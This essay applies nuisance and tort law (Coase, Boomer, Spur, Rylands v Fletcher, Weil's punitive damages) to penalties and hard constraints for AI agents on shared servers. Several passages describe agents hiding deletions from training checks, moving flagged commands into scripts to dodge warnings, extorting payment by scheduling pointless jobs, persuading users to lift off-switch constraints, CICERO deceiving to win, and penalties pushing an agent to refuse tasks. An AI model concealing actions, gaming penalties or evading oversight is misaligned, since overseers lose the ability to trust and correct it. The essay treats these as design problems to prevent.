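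The doctor could likewise have accepted payment not to enforce his injunction. If using the mortars was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, both would have preferred a deal at some price to stopping the pounding.

Coase also argued that both parties cause a nuisance. In *Bryant v Lefever* (1879), a man rebuilt his house with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, which blocked the flow of air and made his neighbour's chimneys smoke into the rooms. Lord Justice Bramwell, who had earlier formulated the rule of give and take, said the neighbour caused the nuisance by lighting fires. Coase replied that both men caused it, because removing either the wall or the fires would have ended the smoke, and that both should take the smoke into account in deciding what to do.

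An impact penalty puts the whole burden of reducing harm on the agent. In the earlier example, the nightly job is worth 100 and does 60 in harm at full speed, but is worth 80 and does 10 in harm when throttled. An agent that treats those harms as fixed throttles the job, for a net gain of 70. But if the other teams can avoid the delay by starting their reports earlier, at a cost of 5, running the job at full speed leaves a net gain of 95. The teams could reach this result by bargaining, with the first team paying the others a little more than 5 to start early.

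*Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* observes that economists were drawn to the first four sections of Coase's article, which fill only seven and a half of its 44 pages. Those sections assume that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase later called very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, write down the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. If these steps cost more than the parties would gain from the bargain, the original allocation of rights stays in place.

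Software can make some of this easier, since an agent can send a thousand offers in a second, but it still has to identify who should receive them. Side effects are often unforeseen, and a team that doesn't know its report depends on a shared disk can't name a price for losing the disk.

Agents could also make it easier to threaten harm for money. Coase acknowledged that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just so that the farmer would pay him to shrink it. He thought such tactics would not change the eventual outcome. But an agent that profits from payments could schedule a thousand pointless jobs and offer to cancel them for a fee. A designer who lets agents trade should therefore not reward them for stopping harm they started only to be paid.

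Coase described the firm as a way of replacing many separate bargains with an administrative decision. The company that owns the servers could therefore order the agent to throttle the job. This also takes work, since a manager would need to learn what every job is worth.

### Four ways to protect an entitlement

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers a framework for cases in which bargaining is difficult. The law must decide who holds an entitlement, such as quiet or the freedom to make noise, and how to protect it. Under a property rule, others may buy the entitlement only at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it without the holder's consent if they pay a price set by a court. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that a liability rule lets people who value the entitlement more than its holder compel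 its transfer without negotiating first.

With two possible holders and two forms of protection, there are four rules. The table applies them to the data team's nightly job, which the agent is running, and leaves out the option of starting the reports earlier. It assumes that bargaining is free and that whoever sets the prices knows the true figures.

| Rule | What happens | Data team's result | Other teams' result |
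|---|---|---|---|
| The other teams can refuse any delay | The data team buys their consent to a throttled job for between 10 and 80 | 0 to 70 | 0 to 70 |
| The other teams must accept delay if paid for it | The agent throttles the job, and the data team pays 10 | 70 | 0 |
| The data team can refuse to slow down | The other teams pay between 20 and 50 for throttling | 100 to 130 | −60 to −30 |
| The data team must slow down if paid for it | The other teams pay 20 for throttling | 100 | −30 |

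As Coase predicted, the agent throttles the job under every rule, and the two results always add up to 70.

The rules lead to different results when bargaining is hard. Suppose there are ten other teams. If each can refuse any delay, a single refusal stops the job and everyone loses the 70. If the data team can refuse to slow down, full speed costs each of the ten an extra 5. None of them will pay 20 alone, and each would rather the others paid, so the job may well run at full speed. If the ten can make the data team slow down by paying it 20, they still have to raise the money between them. Only the rule that makes the data team pay for delay requires no agreement.

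But that rule depends heavily on the price. If the person setting it values every harm at a third of its true size, the data team keeps 80 by running the job at full speed and about 77 by throttling it. The agent then chooses full speed, and the other teams receive 20 for a loss of 60.

TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a commentary on the article, gives the usual advice that property rules suit cases where the value is hard to set in advance and bargaining is easy, while liability rules suit cases where the value is clearer and bargaining is hard. Another team's folder fits a property rule well because the agent has one owner to ask, and that owner may be the only one who knows what the folder is worth. A delay spread over ten teams fits a liability rule better because the agent can measure the delay in minutes but can hardly negotiate with everyone each night.

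A hard constraint on an agent can work as a property rule if the person it protects can lift it. Calabresi and Melamed also discuss inalienability, which means that the holder cannot give up the entitlement even willingly. A constraint against disabling the off switch should probably be one that the user cannot lift. Otherwise an agent would only have to persuade its user to lift the constraint before disabling the switch.

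### The cement works

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (Bergan, 1970, majority opinion), New York's highest court made one of the best-known choices between stopping a harmful activity and allowing it at a price. Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany had damaged the land of seven claimants. The trial court put their total permanent loss at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, which employed over 300 people.

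Under the existing New York rule, the neighbours were entitled to an injunction. In an earlier case, the court had stopped a pulp mill that cost more than a million dollars from polluting a farmer's stream, and had refused to weigh the mill's loss against the farmer's much smaller one. None of the judges in *Boomer* wanted to close the cement plant immediately, so they had to find another remedy.

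The majority ordered an injunction that would end as soon as the company paid for all the permanent damage, past and future. The payment would bind anyone who later bought the claimants' land. Bergan considered giving the company 18 months to eliminate the dust instead, but doubted this would work. The plant already had the most modern equipment available, and better methods depended on research by the whole industry.

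He also remarked that the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. That pressure could have been enormous, because the investment was over 240 times the claimants' combined loss, and with an ordinary injunction each of the seven could have kept the plant closed by refusing to settle. Each would also have had a reason to settle last, when the company had most to lose. Economists call this the hold-out problem, and it is the main argument for a liability rule when many people must consent.

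Judge Jasen, dissenting, accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He argued that because the company was polluting for private profit, it had no right to impose a permanent burden on its neighbours' land. He added that it had known about them when it started production in 1962. He would have closed the plant after 18 months unless the company had solved the problem by then. He also warned that once the company had paid, it would have no incentive to reduce the dust.

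Bergan thought the risk of having to pay damages would encourage cement companies to do research. That may be true of a company deciding how to build its next plant, but Jasen was right about the existing plant, because the company would pay the same amount however much dust the plant later emitted. The stepwise baseline has the same fault, because it also counts a continuing harm only once.

The single payment causes this problem, and a price charged every night would avoid it. The trial court in *Boomer* came closer to this when it refused an injunction and awarded damages only for the harm so far, which left the neighbours free to sue again as more dust fell. Repeated lawsuits are expensive, which is a good reason for a court to settle everything at once, but an agent's penalty can be recalculated every night at almost no cost.

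### The feedlot and the retirement town

In *Spur Industries, Inc. v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* (1972), the Arizona Supreme Court granted an injunction but made the claimant pay for it. Cattle feeding had begun in 1956 in a farming district west of Phoenix, on land that Spur later bought. In 1959 the developer Del Webb bought 20,000 acres nearby for a retirement town, Sun City. Both businesses expanded until they nearly met. By 1967 Spur was feeding 20,000 to 30,000 cattle, which could produce over a million pounds of wet manure a day. Webb complained that the smell and flies had made more than 1,300 plots unfit to sell for housing.

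Webb had foreseen the difficulty. One of its executives agreed in testimony that Webb had planned to keep building towards the feedlot until buyers' resistance made it impossible to go further. Webb had also paid only $750 an acre, while land on the edge of Phoenix cost about $2,000, according to Collins in *Indemnification Of A Nuisance Defendant*. At the Phoenix price, 20,000 acres would have cost $25 million more.

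The court ordered the feedlot to close to protect the residents, who were not parties to the lawsuit. It would have refused to help Webb alone, because Webb had come to the nuisance. It also made Webb compensate Spur for "a reasonable amount of the cost of moving or shutting down". Collins points out that the judgment is unclear about the amount. Another passage refers to the damage Spur suffered as a reasonable and direct result of the injunction, which might be a larger sum.

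This is the rule in the last row of the table, where the harmed party can have the activity stopped if it pays the cost of stopping it. The rule is a compromise between English law, which usually refuses to favour whoever was there first, and a starting-state baseline, which always favours them. Suppose a team launches a new service on a server where an agent has run a heavy job for years. The team could have the job moved but would have to pay for the move, so it would have a good reason to look for a quieter server before launching.

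The rule would be unfair to people who had no real choice about where they went, such as a team that management assigned to the server. It worked in *Spur* because a single developer brought the residents there, profited from the cheap land and could afford to pay.

### When courts stop an activity

English courts long treated the injunction as the normal remedy. In *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting* (1895), a publican complained about noise and vibration from an electricity company's engines, and Lord Justice A. L. Smith set out a test for awarding damages instead. Damages were suitable if the injury was small, could be valued in money and could be adequately compensated by a small payment, and if an injunction would be oppressive to the defendant. Later judges applied these conditions strictly, so a defendant who did serious harm could rarely continue by paying damages.

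In *Coventry v Lawrence*, the racing stadium case, the UK Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to refuse an injunction. According to Chen, a court should still normally refuse one when all four conditions are met, but may also do so when they are not. The court can consider whether the defendant behaved fairly or high-handedly, whether the business would have to close, whether employees would lose their jobs and how many other neighbours the activity affects. The judges did not say how much weight each factor should have. Outside disputes about light, Chen finds little sign of courts refusing an injunction when the four conditions were not met.

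The discretion matters more since *Fearn v Tate Gallery*, because a court can now consider the public value of an activity only when it chooses the remedy. Lord Carnwath's remarks in *Coventry* suggest that in most nuisance cases a court has options between closing a business and leaving it alone. It can limit hours or noise by injunction and also award damages. A designer could similarly cap an agent's share of the processors and charge it for any delay it causes below the cap.

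When a court refuses an injunction, it must decide how to calculate the damages. The traditional measure is the fall in the value of the claimant's land. Some judges in *Coventry* suggested that damages might instead be based on what the defendant gains by avoiding an injunction, or on a reasonable fee for a licence to commit the nuisance. Carnwath doubted that either alternative suited noise and smells, and the court left the question open.

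The measures can lead to very different conduct. Suppose that on another night, running a job at full speed gains the data team 50 and causes the others a loss of 20. If the team must compensate the others for their loss, it keeps 30 and runs the job. If it must hand over its whole gain, it has no reason to run the job, even though doing so would produce a net gain of 30. A negotiated fee would fall between 20 and 50, so both sides would benefit.

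Collins explains that American courts have traditionally awarded damages for a nuisance as a matter of course, and have granted an injunction only when money was inadequate. They often "balance the conveniences", comparing the harm of stopping the activity with the harm of letting it continue. Section 936 of the second Restatement of Torts lists factors for them to consider, including the relative hardship to each side, the interests of the public and how practical it would be to frame and enforce an order.

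*ALI approves the "Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Remedies"* (2026) reports that the American Law Institute approved a new Restatement devoted to remedies in May 2026. It covers injunctions against threatened or continuing torts, along with compensation, punitive damages and the recovery of a wrongdoer's profits. For a designer who wants to follow American law on remedies, it is a better starting point than the 1979 text.

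### A price or a prohibition

The penalty weight λ works like a price, because an agent will cause any amount of harm if the reward is high enough. A hard constraint works like an injunction. The difference between the two is greatest when an action is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous.

Suppose a task is worth 100. It will do 10 in harm with a probability of 0.95, and 1,000 with a probability of 0.05. The expected harm is

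$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 1000 = 59.5$$

With λ at 1, the agent's score is 100 − 59.5 = 40.5, so it goes ahead. A constraint against any action with more than a 1% chance of causing over 500 in harm would stop it.

If the figures are right, and the people affected can bear a loss of 1,000, the priced agent makes the better choice. Over a hundred such tasks, it would produce a net gain of 4,050 on average, while the constrained agent would produce nothing. But the priced agent would almost certainly cause at least one large loss, since the chance of avoiding them all is only about 0.6% ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$).

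The priced agent also has to forecast rare events accurately. The task stops being worthwhile if the true probability of the large harm is just over 9% instead of 5%, and an agent could easily make an error of that size about something it has hardly ever seen. Under the constraint, the decision is the same at 5% and 9%, so the agent only has to judge reliably that the risk is above 1%.

Raising λ does not turn a price into a constraint. With λ above about 1.68, the agent would reject this task but still accept one worth 1,000 with the same risks. A designer could keep raising λ, but the agent would then refuse more and more harmless work.

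Often the best option is to ask the owner first. Suppose that asking tells the agent whether this is one of the dangerous cases, but lowers its result by 5. The agent then goes ahead in the 95% of cases that are safe and stops in the rest, for an average result of 0.95 × 90 − 5 = 80.5, nearly twice the 40.5 it gets by going ahead without asking. An agent allowed to cause harm at a price would ask only if it realised that the owner might know. A rule requiring consent makes it ask every time, an advantage of property rules that is missed if we only compare 40.5 with the zero it gets by always stopping.

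In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter proposed a general way to choose between forbidding an activity and charging for it. He defined a price as money a person must pay to do what the law permits, and a sanction as a penalty for doing what it forbids. Prices work best when officials can measure the harm accurately but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when officials know how they want people to behave but can't measure the harm done when people don't. A mistake in setting a price changes how much of the activity people choose, but a sanction can often be set wrong without affecting behavior, provided it is large enough to make people comply.

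This suggests that the company should charge the agent for the delays it causes on the shared servers, because the agent can measure them and the right amount of delay varies from night to night. The company should prohibit the agent from reading another team's personnel files, because it knows it doesn't want the agent to read them but would struggle to say how much harm reading each page would do.

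Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (1996), argued that a price set at the average harm can work even when nobody can measure the harm in each case. Suppose a delay does 60 in harm on average, and avoiding it costs the data team 30 on some nights and 90 on others, but only the agent knows which kind of night it is. If the agent must pay 60 for causing the delay, it avoids the delay when doing so costs 30 and causes it when avoiding it would cost 90. A ban would waste 30 on every 90 night, and unlimited permission would waste 30 on every 30 night.

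Kaplow and Shavell reached a different conclusion about taking people's possessions. If anyone could take a car by paying a court's estimate of its value, takers would choose the cars that the court had undervalued. An owner who paid one taker to stay away might have to pay the next one too. The same could happen to folders if agents could delete them at a fixed price per gigabyte. Agents short of space would have no reason to spare a small folder that was vital to its owner, and one owner might face dozens of agents. Kaplow and Shavell's argument therefore supports the existing division between trespass, which firmly protects what belongs to others, and nuisance, which puts a price on interference that comes from using one's own property.

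### Who receives the payment?

The λ penalty leads the agent to the same decision as damages would, but it doesn't compensate the teams that are harmed. When the agent throttles the job and its score falls by 10, the data team still has the full 80 and the other teams are still 10 worse off. Under the liability rule, the data team would pay them 10, leaving it with 70 and them with no loss. Compensation matters a great deal to the legal argument because § 826(b) of the Restatement permits some serious harms only if the person responsible pays, and the majority in *Boomer* let the plant continue on the same condition.

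A claim for damages also produces evidence of the harm, because claimants know what they have lost and have to prove it. A penalty depends on the designer's estimate of the harm, and nobody outside the system may ever learn that the estimate was wrong. A language-model agent also usually receives its rewards during training. When it later delays a stranger's work, there may be no score to reduce, unless the system includes something like Overman and Bayati's controller, which adjusts λ as it runs.

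Designers could use repair as a partial substitute for damages. An agent that has deleted a folder could restore it from a backup, and one that has delayed a report could give up its own processor time until the report is finished. Repair helps the people who were harmed, and it doesn't require anyone to put a price on the loss. But the reward for repair has to be set carefully. Suppose the penalty for deleting the folder is 10 points. If restoring it earns 12, the agent can gain by deleting folders and restoring them, and if restoring it earns nothing, the agent has no reason to try. A refund of 6 would make repair worthwhile, as long as the work of restoring the folder lowers the agent's score by less than 6, and would still leave the agent worse off than if it had never touched the folder. The remaining 4 points could reflect the hours when the owner had to work without it.

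When a loss cannot be repaired, as with a missed deadline or a leaked file, the people affected at least need to know what happened. Notice before the job starts lets them object or take simple precautions, as the other teams could by starting their reports earlier. If they are told afterwards, they can still look for damage and claim for it. But people would soon stop reading if an agent reported every second of delay, so it needs a threshold for notice as well as for the penalty. The agent should also keep a record that someone else can check, because its own report may repeat its mistakes.

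A compensation fund would come closest to damages. Each team could pay into the fund based on the delays its agents cause, and the fund could compensate the delayed teams in money or processor time. If an agent's reward also fell by the amount its team paid, the agent would take those delays into account. Coase's argument suggests a drawback to full compensation, which is that teams that lose nothing from a delay have no reason to avoid it by starting earlier. The fund could instead pay slightly less than the full loss, or pay only for harm that the delayed teams could not easily have prevented.

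Such a fund would be fairly simple to run inside one company. But people outside the company would have to discover that an agent had harmed them and identify its operator, which is much harder than identifying the cement works next door.

### Legal remedies as a model for negative rewards

Developers might still learn from damages how large a penalty should be. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) suggests that developers choosing negative rewards consult the research on how legal remedies influence behaviour. Disgorgement makes wrongdoers give up everything they gained, leaving them no better off, while punitive damages leave them worse off than if they had behaved properly.

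One of Boeglin's examples is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Meta trained CICERO to be honest, but the rewards for winning seem to have overcome that training. Boeglin argues that CICERO might have stayed honest if it had received no reward for victories won by deception.

In the archive example, deleting last year's records earns the agent 1, and the slower route earns 0.7. A compensatory penalty equal to the harm would stop the deletion only if the harm were more than 0.3. Disgorgement would cancel the whole reward for a task completed by deletion, so the agent would prefer the slower route even if the harm were tiny or unknown. Disgorgement therefore suits acts that a designer wants to forbid, while a compensatory penalty suits acts that are sometimes worth doing despite the harm.

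These figures apply only if the training process catches every violation. If it catches only one deletion in ten, the agent can expect 0.9 from deleting the archive even with disgorgement, which is more than the 0.7 from the slower route. To deter deletion, the designer would have to add a punitive penalty of more than 2 for each deletion caught. Economists have long argued for punitive damages on the same grounds. If wrongdoers often escape, those who are caught must pay more so that the average penalty is still high enough to deter.

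Boeglin acknowledges that sanctions designed for people will not always work the same way on AI systems. But economists usually analyse remedies by assuming a rational actor who responds perfectly to incentives, and he sees no obvious reason why this assumption would fit AI systems less well than it fits people. He also notes that a negative reward works only if it outweighs what the system gains by misbehaving. He offers the proposal to developers but does not test it by training a model.

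A larger penalty also does more harm when it is applied by mistake. Suppose the designer raises the punitive penalty to 20, and the training process wrongly flags 5% of the runs in which the agent took the slower route. The agent's average reward for that route is then 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.335, so it does better by refusing the task.

Penalising only the violations that training catches can also teach an agent to hide them. The agent avoids the penalty whether it leaves the archive alone or deletes it and hides the deletion, and the larger the penalty, the more it gains from learning to hide. A company that pollutes has a similar incentive to conceal it, but courts can question its employees and seize its documents, and neighbours can often smell the smoke. A designer would therefore do better to improve detection before raising a penalty, for example by comparing the disk before and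 after each run instead of relying on the agent's account. If training caught half of all deletions, disgorgement alone would be enough, since deleting the archive would then earn an average of only 0.5.

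## What about harms too large or too widely spread for neighbours to settle?

Damages work only if the wrongdoer can pay them and someone has lost enough to make a claim worthwhile. A burst dam may do more damage than its owner can pay for. If a thousand agents each slow a website slightly, the site's owner may have no good reason to sue over any one of them. Courts have treated these as separate problems.

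### Strict liability

In about 1860, the Lancashire mill owners John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for their mill. The two men found old mine shafts filled with rubbish and did not take proper care over them. Nobody realised that the shafts led, through disused tunnels, to a neighbour's coal mine. As the reservoir filled, the water broke through and flooded the mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made Rylands and Horrocks pay for the damage, even though they had known of no weakness.

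The judges adopted a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below. People who bring onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at their peril. Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, so it does not cover water that gathers there by itself. Lord Cranworth added that owners are responsible however careful they have been. This is strict liability, which differs from negligence, where people are liable only if they were careless.

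English judges have since narrowed the rule. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a pipe supplying 66 council flats failed without anyone's fault, and the water washed away the embankment under a high-pressure gas main. The gas company could not recover the cost of making the main safe. Lord Bingham held that the rule applies only if the thing kept on the land would create an exceptionally high risk if it escaped, however unlikely an escape may be, and the use of the land is extraordinary for its time and place. An ordinary water pipe met neither condition. He also thought the rule did not cover death or personal injury, and observed that few if any claimants had won on it alone in 60 years.

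American courts apply strict liability more widely, to "abnormally dangerous" activities. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes these as uncommon activities that create large risks even when people are careful, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI systems as one of these activities. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would do this by statute for catastrophic harm.

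Weil argues that negligence law rarely questions an activity itself. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth making. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He seems right about the law, but Weil's distinction is still useful to a designer. An agent that only has to follow a list of precautions, such as making a backup first, may carry out a risky change to a database for a trivial benefit. If it also faces a penalty for any harm it causes, it has a reason to consider whether the change is worth making.

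A penalty imposed after a disaster may come too late. Courts can grant an injunction before any harm occurs, but they usually want proof that serious harm is both likely and imminent. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper maker who needed clean river water sued a company that was heaping chemical waste upstream. The judge refused an injunction because nothing had leaked and the company might still prevent a leak, but he allowed the paper maker to return to court if the danger grew. Waiting makes sense when a waste heap takes years to leak, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so a designer has to block dangerous acts at a much lower probability of harm than a court would require.

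### Actors who cannot pay

Strict liability deters only people with something to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. In his model, a person spends an amount $x$ on care, and $p(x)$ is the probability of an accident that does harm $h$. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

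$$x + p(x)\,h$$

Under strict liability, a person with assets $y$ smaller than $h$, and no particular fear of risk, minimises $x + p(x)\,y$ instead.

Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. It prevents $8,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth taking. But under strict liability, it saves the person with $30,000 only 8% of their assets, or $2,400, so they skip it. Under negligence, they would take it if courts regard it as reasonable care, because taking it then removes their whole liability, which saves them 10% of their assets, or $3,000. With assets of $20,000, they would skip it under either rule.

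Ramakrishnan applies this to AI companies. Suppose a company worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways. The safer release carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the more profitable one carries a 1% risk of five trillion. The company would lose everything in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company had taken reasonable care.

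An agent has no assets, but a capped penalty leaves it in the same position. Relative reachability has such a cap, as the hundred vases showed. Under AUP, the penalty for lost prospects cannot exceed the penalty weight λ. In Overman and Bayati's controller, if wiping one disk already reaches the top of the loss scale, wiping fifty counts the same. Designers have a reason to use such caps, because a single enormous penalty can destabilise training. But once an agent is close to the cap, further destruction adds almost nothing to its penalty.

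Shavell's remedies for people who cannot pay work unevenly for agents:

- Compulsory insurance makes people take proper care if insurers can see how careful they are. If insurers cannot, it may make people less careful, because they no longer risk their own assets.
- Extending liability to a party with money and control, as when an employer pays for an employee's tort, would reach the company that operates the agent. It changes what the agent does only if the company then redesigns it.
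- Safety regulation requires precautions in advance, much as a hard constraint does. It depends on the regulator knowing which precautions work, and it does not discourage people from doing too much of a dangerous activity.

The comparison with negligence also suggests rewarding agents for precautions that someone can check. An agent that earns a fixed reward for making and testing a backup before deleting data has the same incentive to do so whether the data are worth a thousand dollars or a billion.

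### Paying for near misses

Insurance can raise the limit on what a company can pay, but Weil told Filan in a 2024 interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore proposes charging developers for such risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them.

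In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

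Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A claimant's punitive award is

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

$N$ is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, $C_P$ is the claimant's own loss, and $C_T$ is the total compensable harm expected from the system. $E_P$ measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average of $E_P$ over all the compensable harms. The developer of a system that misprints an invoice would therefore owe little for the risk of extinction, while the developer of one that deceives its supervisors might owe a great deal. The court must estimate $N$ from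 what the developer knew or should have known when it deployed the system, because the system has probably been withdrawn by the time of the trial.

The $20 million figure assumes that the smaller accident was bound to happen. If deployment had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to such a lawsuit, $C_T$ would fall from $10 million to $1 million and each award would rise to $200 million. The awards would total $20 billion, twice the insurance limit Weil mentioned. Weil accepts that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times what is insurable if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but cannot deter the worst risks if there are only ten near misses.

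The law is also an obstacle, because American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the claimant's loss. Estimating $N$ is an even harder problem. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury has at least seen the system fail. This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require companies to cut a test network off from the internet without first putting a monetary value on extinction.

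The most troubling objection is that companies might avoid paying by eliminating the near misses without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the elasticity terms to discourage it. Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for risks, since every test that finds one may become evidence against them. He concludes that governments or neutral experts should check safety before release. That seems right where a single failure could be irreversible, since there may be no near misses beforehand.

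### Penalising an agent for the risk it took

Near misses could be more useful in training an agent than in court. Suppose a shortcut leads to disaster once in a million runs, and the penalty for a disaster is 10 million points. The average penalty is then 10 points per run. But if the agent takes the shortcut 100,000 times in training, there is a 90% chance that it never meets a disaster and learns that the shortcut carries no penalty. If near misses occur once in every 1,000 runs, the agent will meet about 100 of them, and a penalty of 10,000 points for each brings the average to the correct 10 points per run.

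In a near miss, an agent might use credentials for the live database to run a command that empties a folder, when the folder happens to be empty already. Comparing the disk before and after would show no harm, but the designer would still penalise the command. Testers don't have to wait for a near miss, because they can put a decoy database within the agent's reach and see whether it uses the credentials.

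Impact penalties do some of this already. AUP uses the agent's average prospects, so an action with a 1% chance of wiping out everything the agent could achieve incurs a penalty of about 0.01λ immediately, whether or not the loss happens. A penalty that compares only the states the agent actually reaches would be zero for that risk whenever the loss doesn't happen. But AUP can penalize a danger only if the agent's model of the world includes it, and the cap still limits the penalty. AUP also ignores a risk that falls entirely on other people.

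Agents, like companies, might learn to remove the warning instead of the risk, for example by putting flagged commands in a script. Weil's elasticity terms suggest choosing what to penalise by asking whether avoiding the near miss would also prevent the disaster. An agent that avoided a flagged command might still cause the disaster, but if it never picked up the live credentials, it could not touch the database.

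### Public nuisance

Someone who blocks a public road may delay thousands of people by a few minutes each. None of them has lost the use of their own land, so they can't sue for private nuisance, and few would sue over such a short delay anyway. The blockage is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. An official usually brings the case, either to prosecute the person responsible or to get the road cleared.

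A private person can claim damages for a public nuisance only after suffering a "special injury", traditionally one different in kind from everybody else's. In the standard example, from an English case of 1535, a rider who falls into a trench dug across the highway can sue, but travellers who merely have to go round it cannot. This rule spares the courts thousands of small claims, but it also means that nobody is held responsible for the travellers' lost time unless an official acts.

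American cities, states and tribes have tried to use public nuisance against much larger harms. *On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg, 2024) describes their lawsuits against energy companies, social media platforms, and makers of guns, lead paint and opioid painkillers. State supreme courts have mostly been sceptical, but some lower courts have been more receptive, and the threat of liability has helped to produce settlements worth billions. In 2022 three pharmacy chains agreed to pay $13.8 billion over opioids.

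Supporters say that public nuisance gives courts broad power over widespread harm, especially when other branches of government fail to act. Opponents reply that it was never meant to compensate individual injuries. Goldberg looks for the limit in what public and private nuisance have in common, which is wrongful interference with people's access to, or use of, physical spaces or resources. In public nuisance, the space or resource is shared. A blocked road easily qualifies on that view, but a product that injures its buyers at home fits much less easily.

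Goldberg's narrower idea suits an agent better, because an agent can recognise a shared resource with limited capacity, such as a clinic's appointment slots or the queue of reports that volunteers on a software project have to read. An instruction to avoid all widespread harm would have no clear limit. An agent that books five appointments and cancels four has harmed nobody in particular, but people who needed the cancelled slots may have gone without an appointment.

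### A thousand small burdens

A website's capacity is such a resource, although a private company may own it. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a company that compared auctions across many sites used software that queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, which was at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received. eBay did not claim that this traffic alone had damaged its system. Judge Ronald Whyte, of the federal court in California, still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches while the case continued. He thought refusing the order would encourage others to search eBay in the same way until customers could no longer get through. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, the California Supreme Court later attributed the eBay ruling to this threat of overload.

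Lord Justice James had made a similar point in *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about a blocked passage. He reasoned that one wheelbarrow left in the passage may inconvenience nobody but a hundred may block it, and that none of the hundred owners can defend himself by saying his own barrow did no harm.

James was imagining barrows that were already there, while Whyte acted partly on what other companies might do later. Restricting someone because of imitators who may never appear can be unfair, and the same reasoning would forbid anyone to visit a popular bakery at eight in the morning. This objection is much weaker for AI agents, because thousands of copies of one model, given similar requests, are likely to make similar choices. A rule for one copy is therefore a rule for all of them.

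Automated traffic already burdens some sites. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that its bandwidth use for downloads of images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they read obscure pages that its local caches do not hold. Counting visits can therefore badly understate the burden. Much of the bot traffic came from crawlers gathering material to train AI models rather than from agents running errands for users, so these figures do not show how much load agents add.

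An example shows why a limit on each agent fails. Suppose a site can answer 1,000 requests a second and its human visitors make 700. One agent making a request every two seconds does no harm, because the site has spare capacity. With 1,000 such agents, the site receives 1,200 requests a second and 200 of them fail. If the failures fall at random, about 117 of those failed requests come from human visitors.

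Suppose the designer sets the tolerated amount θ at one failed request per second for each agent. If any one agent left, the site would receive 1,199.5 requests a second and 199.5 would fail. Each agent is responsible for half a failure per second, which is below θ, so the total penalty for all 1,000 agents is zero.

A company that runs all the agents can avoid this by adding up their harm before it subtracts the tolerated amount. This is the same remedy as measuring the total delay over a night when an agent splits its work into small jobs. It does not help when the agents belong to 50 companies and each company's total is small.

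### Dividing up a shared harm

Research on side effects has mostly studied one agent at a time, and studies of several agents have usually involved only a few cooperative ones. The agent that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained to return a shared key could prevent a large loss to one other agent while giving up little itself. On the crowded website, however, no single agent can prevent more than one failed request every two seconds.

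*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) comes closer to the problem. It considers robots that have separate tasks but cause side effects through their combined actions. The method divides the joint penalty among the robots, and each then plans on its own. As in Saisubramanian's earlier method, each robot puts its task first and has an agreed slack. This works for a fleet with a single designer, but rival companies would have to agree on how to divide the blame, and someone would have to observe all their agents.

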